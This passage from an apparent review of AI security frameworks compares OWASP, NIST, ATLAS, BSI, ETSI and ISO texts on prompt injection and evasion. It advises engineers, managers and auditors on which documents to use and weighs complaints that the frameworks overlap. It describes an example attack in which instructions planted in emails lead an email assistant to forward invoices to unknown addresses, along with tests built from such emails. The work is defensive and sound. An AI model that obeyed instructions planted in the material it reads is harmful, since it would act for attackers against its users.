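| NCSC blog post | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Five-country guidance on agents | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
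| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |

The BSI guide is marked "No" for evasion because it deals with language models, although its title suggests otherwise. ISO/IEC 42001 is marked "No" throughout because it sets requirements for managing AI, so the row is not a criticism of the standard.

The frameworks are weakest on testing. Only ATLAS has a reasonably complete testing procedure for prompt injection, and no text in the table has one for evasion. This matches what participants told NIST about the difficulty of testing. OWASP publishes some of the missing detail in its separate AI Testing Guide. A reader of the Top 10 could easily miss the guide's procedure for prompt injection, AITG-APP-01, which *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) cites.

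The table leaves out how to build a control and who is responsible for it. The BSI guide and OWASP's entry on excessive agency are the most helpful for building a safer assistant. ETSI's standard, Google's map and the five-country guidance are the clearest about who is responsible.

### Which document to open first

An engineer building the email assistant should start with OWASP's entry on excessive agency, which explains how to limit the assistant's tools and permissions. The BSI guide is the next one to read if the assistant needs to be split into two models, and ATLAS lists attacks to test it with. An engineer training the file classifier should start with the OWASP AI Exchange, then check NIST's taxonomy to see which kinds of defence adaptive attacks have broken.

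For the email assistant, a security manager should first read David C's post for the NCSC, because it is short and may persuade her to leave out the send command before anyone builds it. For the file classifier, ISO/IEC 27090 is a good first choice, since its coverage of evasion, about a page, is enough to prepare questions for a vendor. The AI RMF can then help her decide who is accountable for each system.

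An auditor should begin with whatever the company claims to follow, such as a contract, ISO/IEC 42001 or ETSI's standard. ETSI's mandatory provisions can serve as a checklist for either system. The auditor will also need ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy to judge whether the company's tests used serious attacks, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains nothing to compare the tests with.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) suggests a practical way to connect these documents. A team takes each risk on OWASP's list, writes tests for it, and uses NIST's functions to run the tests and record the evidence. For the invoice attack, the work could be divided like this:

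1. The manager decides that the assistant may write only to addresses the company already knows, and records who accepted the remaining risk.
2. The engineer enforces the rule in ordinary code, plants instructions in test emails and counts how many messages reach an unknown address.
3. The auditor compares the count with the mail server's records and checks that the tested version is the one in use.

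The same division of labor works for the file classifier. The manager decides how many infections a year the company can tolerate, and the engineer gets from this a pass mark for the classifier when it is tested on altered malware. The auditor then checks that the altered files in the test still worked, because catching broken malware shouldn't count toward the pass mark.

### Are there too many frameworks?

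Practitioners and security companies have complained for some time that the frameworks overlap. Slides from an April 2025 workshop by NIST (2025) record requests to extend existing frameworks rather than reinvent them, and to map concepts between them. CoSAI argues for "convergence, not proliferation" and says teams waste time reconciling terms instead of building defences. CoSAI's own work also adds to the number of documents, as do the rival methods researchers propose.

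The usual reply to critics is that the frameworks serve different purposes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* calls NIST's framework "the operating model" and OWASP's list "the field manual". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also finds less disorder than the critics do, stating that the security literature has converged on a small set of authoritative threat catalogues, chiefly OWASP's lists and ATLAS.

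The reply is convincing for different kinds of document. ATLAS doesn't give managers what they need to accept a risk, and engineers can't build a filter from ISO/IEC 42001. A merged text would be too long for either group.

Overlap also adds little work when the documents agree. A read-only login for the email assistant follows the least-privilege advice of OWASP, the BSI, ETSI and SP 800-53. The company can test it once and use the same record for all four. Mappings such as the appendix to OWASP's 2026 list make this easier.

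The complaint that there are too many frameworks is much harder to answer when the documents are of the same kind. OWASP alone covers prompt injection in its list for language models, its list for agents, the AI Exchange and the AI Testing Guide. According to the references in *SoK* (2026), the entry in the language model list is now eight pages long, yet some of the most useful advice is in other entries. ATLAS, SAIF and Cisco's catalogue cover many of the same topics in different terms. A developer who just wants to stop an email from making an assistant forward invoices has good reason to find this excessive.

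More catalogues won't solve the remaining problem either. Threat modelling means working out how someone might attack a system. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026) starts from its four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Cheah, a member of a working group at the professional association ISACA, places ATLAS under the second question and argues that a taxonomy alone is not enough. The sparse testing columns in the table suggest that the fourth question needs the most work.

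The frameworks are less useful to the owner of a file classifier, who has to defend against evasion. Nine of the 13 texts in the table specify a control for prompt injection, but only five specify one for evasion, and OWASP's dedicated list for machine learning is still a draft. Finishing that list, with a test procedure for each attack, would help that owner more than another framework for language models.
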